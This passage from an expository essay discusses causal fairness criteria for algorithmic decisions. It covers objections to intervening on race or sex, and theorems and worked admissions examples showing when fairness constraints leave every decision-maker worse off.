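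The second is the scholarship example described earlier. Richer students can buy better preparation and take a test several times, so Zheng and colleagues write that people often consider test scores inadmissible. Yet a high score from a poor student may show unusual resilience. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, would presume that SAT scores are job-related. Criminal records are a similar case. Salimi and colleagues treated prior convictions as admissible in their experiment on reoffending, but the use of criminal records in hiring is contested. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the commission revoked its Obama-era guidance on arrest and conviction records.

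Switching from variables to paths does not remove the difficulty. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) notes that some effects along a single path may be fair and others unfair. The more promising remedy is to measure the acceptable part separately. A lender that recorded local employment prospects could declare that variable admissible and leave the postcode inadmissible. Another approach, used in LatentPre, is to try to infer the acceptable part from the data, which has the problems described earlier.

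### Can anyone set a person's gender or race?

Every version of K-fairness contains do(S = s), an intervention nobody can carry out. Statisticians express the resulting doubt in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Anyone who speaks of the effect of race must first say what it would mean to change a person's race without changing the rest of the person.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection to causal graphs, which assume *modularity*, meaning that one mechanism can change without altering the others. Drawing an arrow from sex to department therefore assumes that sex is a separate trait that would keep its meaning if men and women chose departments in the same way. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

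In their analogy with religion, belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass help to make up what Catholicism is, rather than being effects of being Catholic. It therefore makes no sense to ask for the effect of "Catholic" while holding all of them fixed. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is hydroxide.

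A second example shows why this matters for fairness. A college that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, perhaps cruelly, but earlobes have no social significance. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already shapes careers, expectations and standing. The downstream variables in the graph therefore give the direct arrow its moral weight. If so, asking how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics may reveal little about discrimination in a world where, in the paper's phrase, "math is a male-y thing".

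One reply is to narrow the intervention to something a person can do. Kilbertus and colleagues separate the attribute from proxies such as names, which are easier to manipulate. Nilforoshan and colleagues point to experiments that change how a decision-maker *perceives* race, such as by changing the name on a job application. One can also read S as an entry on a form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves illustrate do(S) by imagining that every applicant must report the same sex.

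These readings are clear, but they exclude most of the effects the definition would otherwise cover. Changing a form after the applicant has chosen a department and taken up hobbies cannot affect either, so the paths S → D → O and S → H → O disappear and only the influence of the entry itself remains. A classifier that never sees the entry would satisfy the definition with any admissible set, even if it penalised captains of the women's chess team. Changing perceptions earlier, such as a teacher's perception of a pupil, restores some of the later paths, but each such experiment covers only one part of a person's life.

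Another reply, from Silva (2024) in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends the broader intervention. Silva calls it a "zombie" argument to conclude that no aspect of race can be a cause merely because no single intervention controls all of them. This is a better answer to the demand for a manipulation than to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that the aspects can be separated at all. A defender could add that the intervention need only switch the sex of one applicant at a time, which would leave the social meaning of mathematics intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can imagine such changes to individuals, but deny that these isolate a general effect of sex.

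Even if the objection is right, part of the guarantee holds, because a classifier that uses only admissible variables gives the same output distribution to any two people with the same admissible values. Verifying this does not require imagining a change of gender. The objection matters most for K-fairness when K leaves out some of the inputs, because one must then predict how a person's hobbies or test scores would differ if their gender were different. It also affects the choice of admissible variables, because if department choice is part of what gender means, using the department as an input is not clearly different from using gender.

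Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a social category. They do not turn these diagrams into a test for a classifier, and they acknowledge that one would still need a moral theory of which treatment is wrongful.

### When fairness constraints make everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what causal fairness costs when a decision-maker has goals such as graduating more students and admitting a more diverse class. In their setting, a college can admit at most a fixed share of applicants. The value of admitting someone with record x is

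$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot 1[s = 1]$$

The second term adds λ for each member of an under-represented group (S = 1). Decision-makers may give diversity different weights λ, but λ is never negative. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy within the same budget is better for every decision-maker.

In the simulation, 100,000 applicants apply to a college that can admit half of them. About a third belong to group 1, which has fewer educational opportunities on average. Race S influences educational opportunities E, which influence academic preparation M, and both E and M influence a test score T. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. The fairness rule forbids the effect of race along the path S → E → T → O, which might reflect access to test preparation or cultural bias in the test.

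The only policy that satisfies this rule for every combination of race and score is a lottery that admits each applicant with the same probability. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Take the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission. The rule requires that the same people would have the same average chance if their race were switched along the forbidden path.
2. Their scores after the switch could take any value. An average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that chance.
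3. Apply the same rule to all remaining applicants. After the switch, each would have a record from a group in which everyone has the highest chance, so they must have it too.

A lottery ignores preparation, and another policy within the budget produces more graduates and a more diverse class. Requiring counterfactual fairness leads to the same lottery. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could select by age but still not by score. The argument fails if switching race would change everyone's score by the same known amount, since the college could then adjust its cut-offs by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely.

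Their general theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two definitions based on what would happen to applicants if admitted. It says that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy satisfying one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated. It makes several assumptions:

- Decision-makers rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on who is worth admitting at all.
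- No sizeable block of applicants has exactly the same value.
- For path-specific fairness, the rule compares applicants within a finite number of categories, and at least two of these contain members of every group.

The proof uses the fact that efficient policies have one cut-off on u for each group. With two groups, the budget and the fairness rule in one category fix both cut-offs, so the rule can hold in a second category only by coincidence. "Almost every" excludes such coincidences, just as the usual defence of faithfulness does. It does not establish how large the loss is.

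### Does the result reach justifiable fairness?

The theorem does not cover justifiable fairness, and the admissions example shows that its result does not automatically apply to this definition. Suppose the test score is admissible and the college uses one cut-off for everyone without looking at race. Every path from race to the decision then passes through the score, so the policy is justifiably fair.

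Whether the policy is efficient depends on the applicants at the cut-off. In the simulated model, members of group 1 are less prepared on average than others with the same score, because a noisy score only partly reflects the difference in preparation. If 60% of the group 1 applicants at the cut-off would graduate, compared with 64% of the others there, a decision-maker with λ = 0.04 values the two equally. If graduation rates also rise with the score in each group, this decision-maker wants to admit exactly the applicants above the common cut-off. No alternative can then be better for every decision-maker, so the policy is not strongly dominated.

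Either of two changes reverses the verdict. The first is to make preparation, which the committee cannot observe, the only admissible variable. Every cut-off on the score is then unfair because, among equally prepared applicants, those with more opportunities still score higher. A lottery satisfies the criterion but is dominated by another policy. The second change is to keep the score admissible but assume that the test understates the ability of group 1, so that 70% of its members at the cut-off would graduate. Lowering their cut-off and raising the other group's would then increase both graduation and diversity, but it would violate justifiable fairness because the classifier would have to use race.

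The loss from requiring justifiable fairness thus depends on the admissible set and on how well the admissible variables measure what matters. A small set can require deciding by lottery, while a larger one may cause no loss by this standard.

### Replies to the efficiency argument

The theorem covers only preferences that u can express. Someone who thinks race should not influence a decision through biased tests, even if fewer students graduate as a result, cares about how the college decides as well as whom it admits. That person may still favour a "dominated" policy. *Unfair Utility Functions* argues that the utility function itself can be unfair.

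Silva also argues that if students from a disadvantaged group graduate less often because of obstacles that persist after admission, a policy that maximises graduation treats those obstacles as a fact about the applicants. Silva concedes that admitting people who are more likely to fail may not help them if they bear the burden of failure, and proposes sharing that burden, for example through public or charitable funds for borrowers, or easier transfers between university programmes. These measures would address part of the problem through institutions rather than the classifier.

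Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness constrains a prediction, and a college can then add other aims when it allocates places, such as a minimum intake from some background. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the constraint to the decision itself. A fair prediction could avoid a lottery. For example, two applicants might both score 70, although the first has a disability that makes study harder. The first would have scored 80 without the disability, and the second would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's actual and counterfactual scores gives 75 to the first and 65 to the second, so the greater achievement gets the higher prediction.

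This works only if the model can infer each person's other score. Silva accepts that no experiment can test such assumptions about individuals. When the other score is uncertain, an exact constraint on individual predictions leads back towards the lottery.

The dominating policies generally use different cut-offs for different races, an option that the US Supreme Court largely closed to American colleges in its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences and stating any preference for diversity openly in the utility function. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people value.
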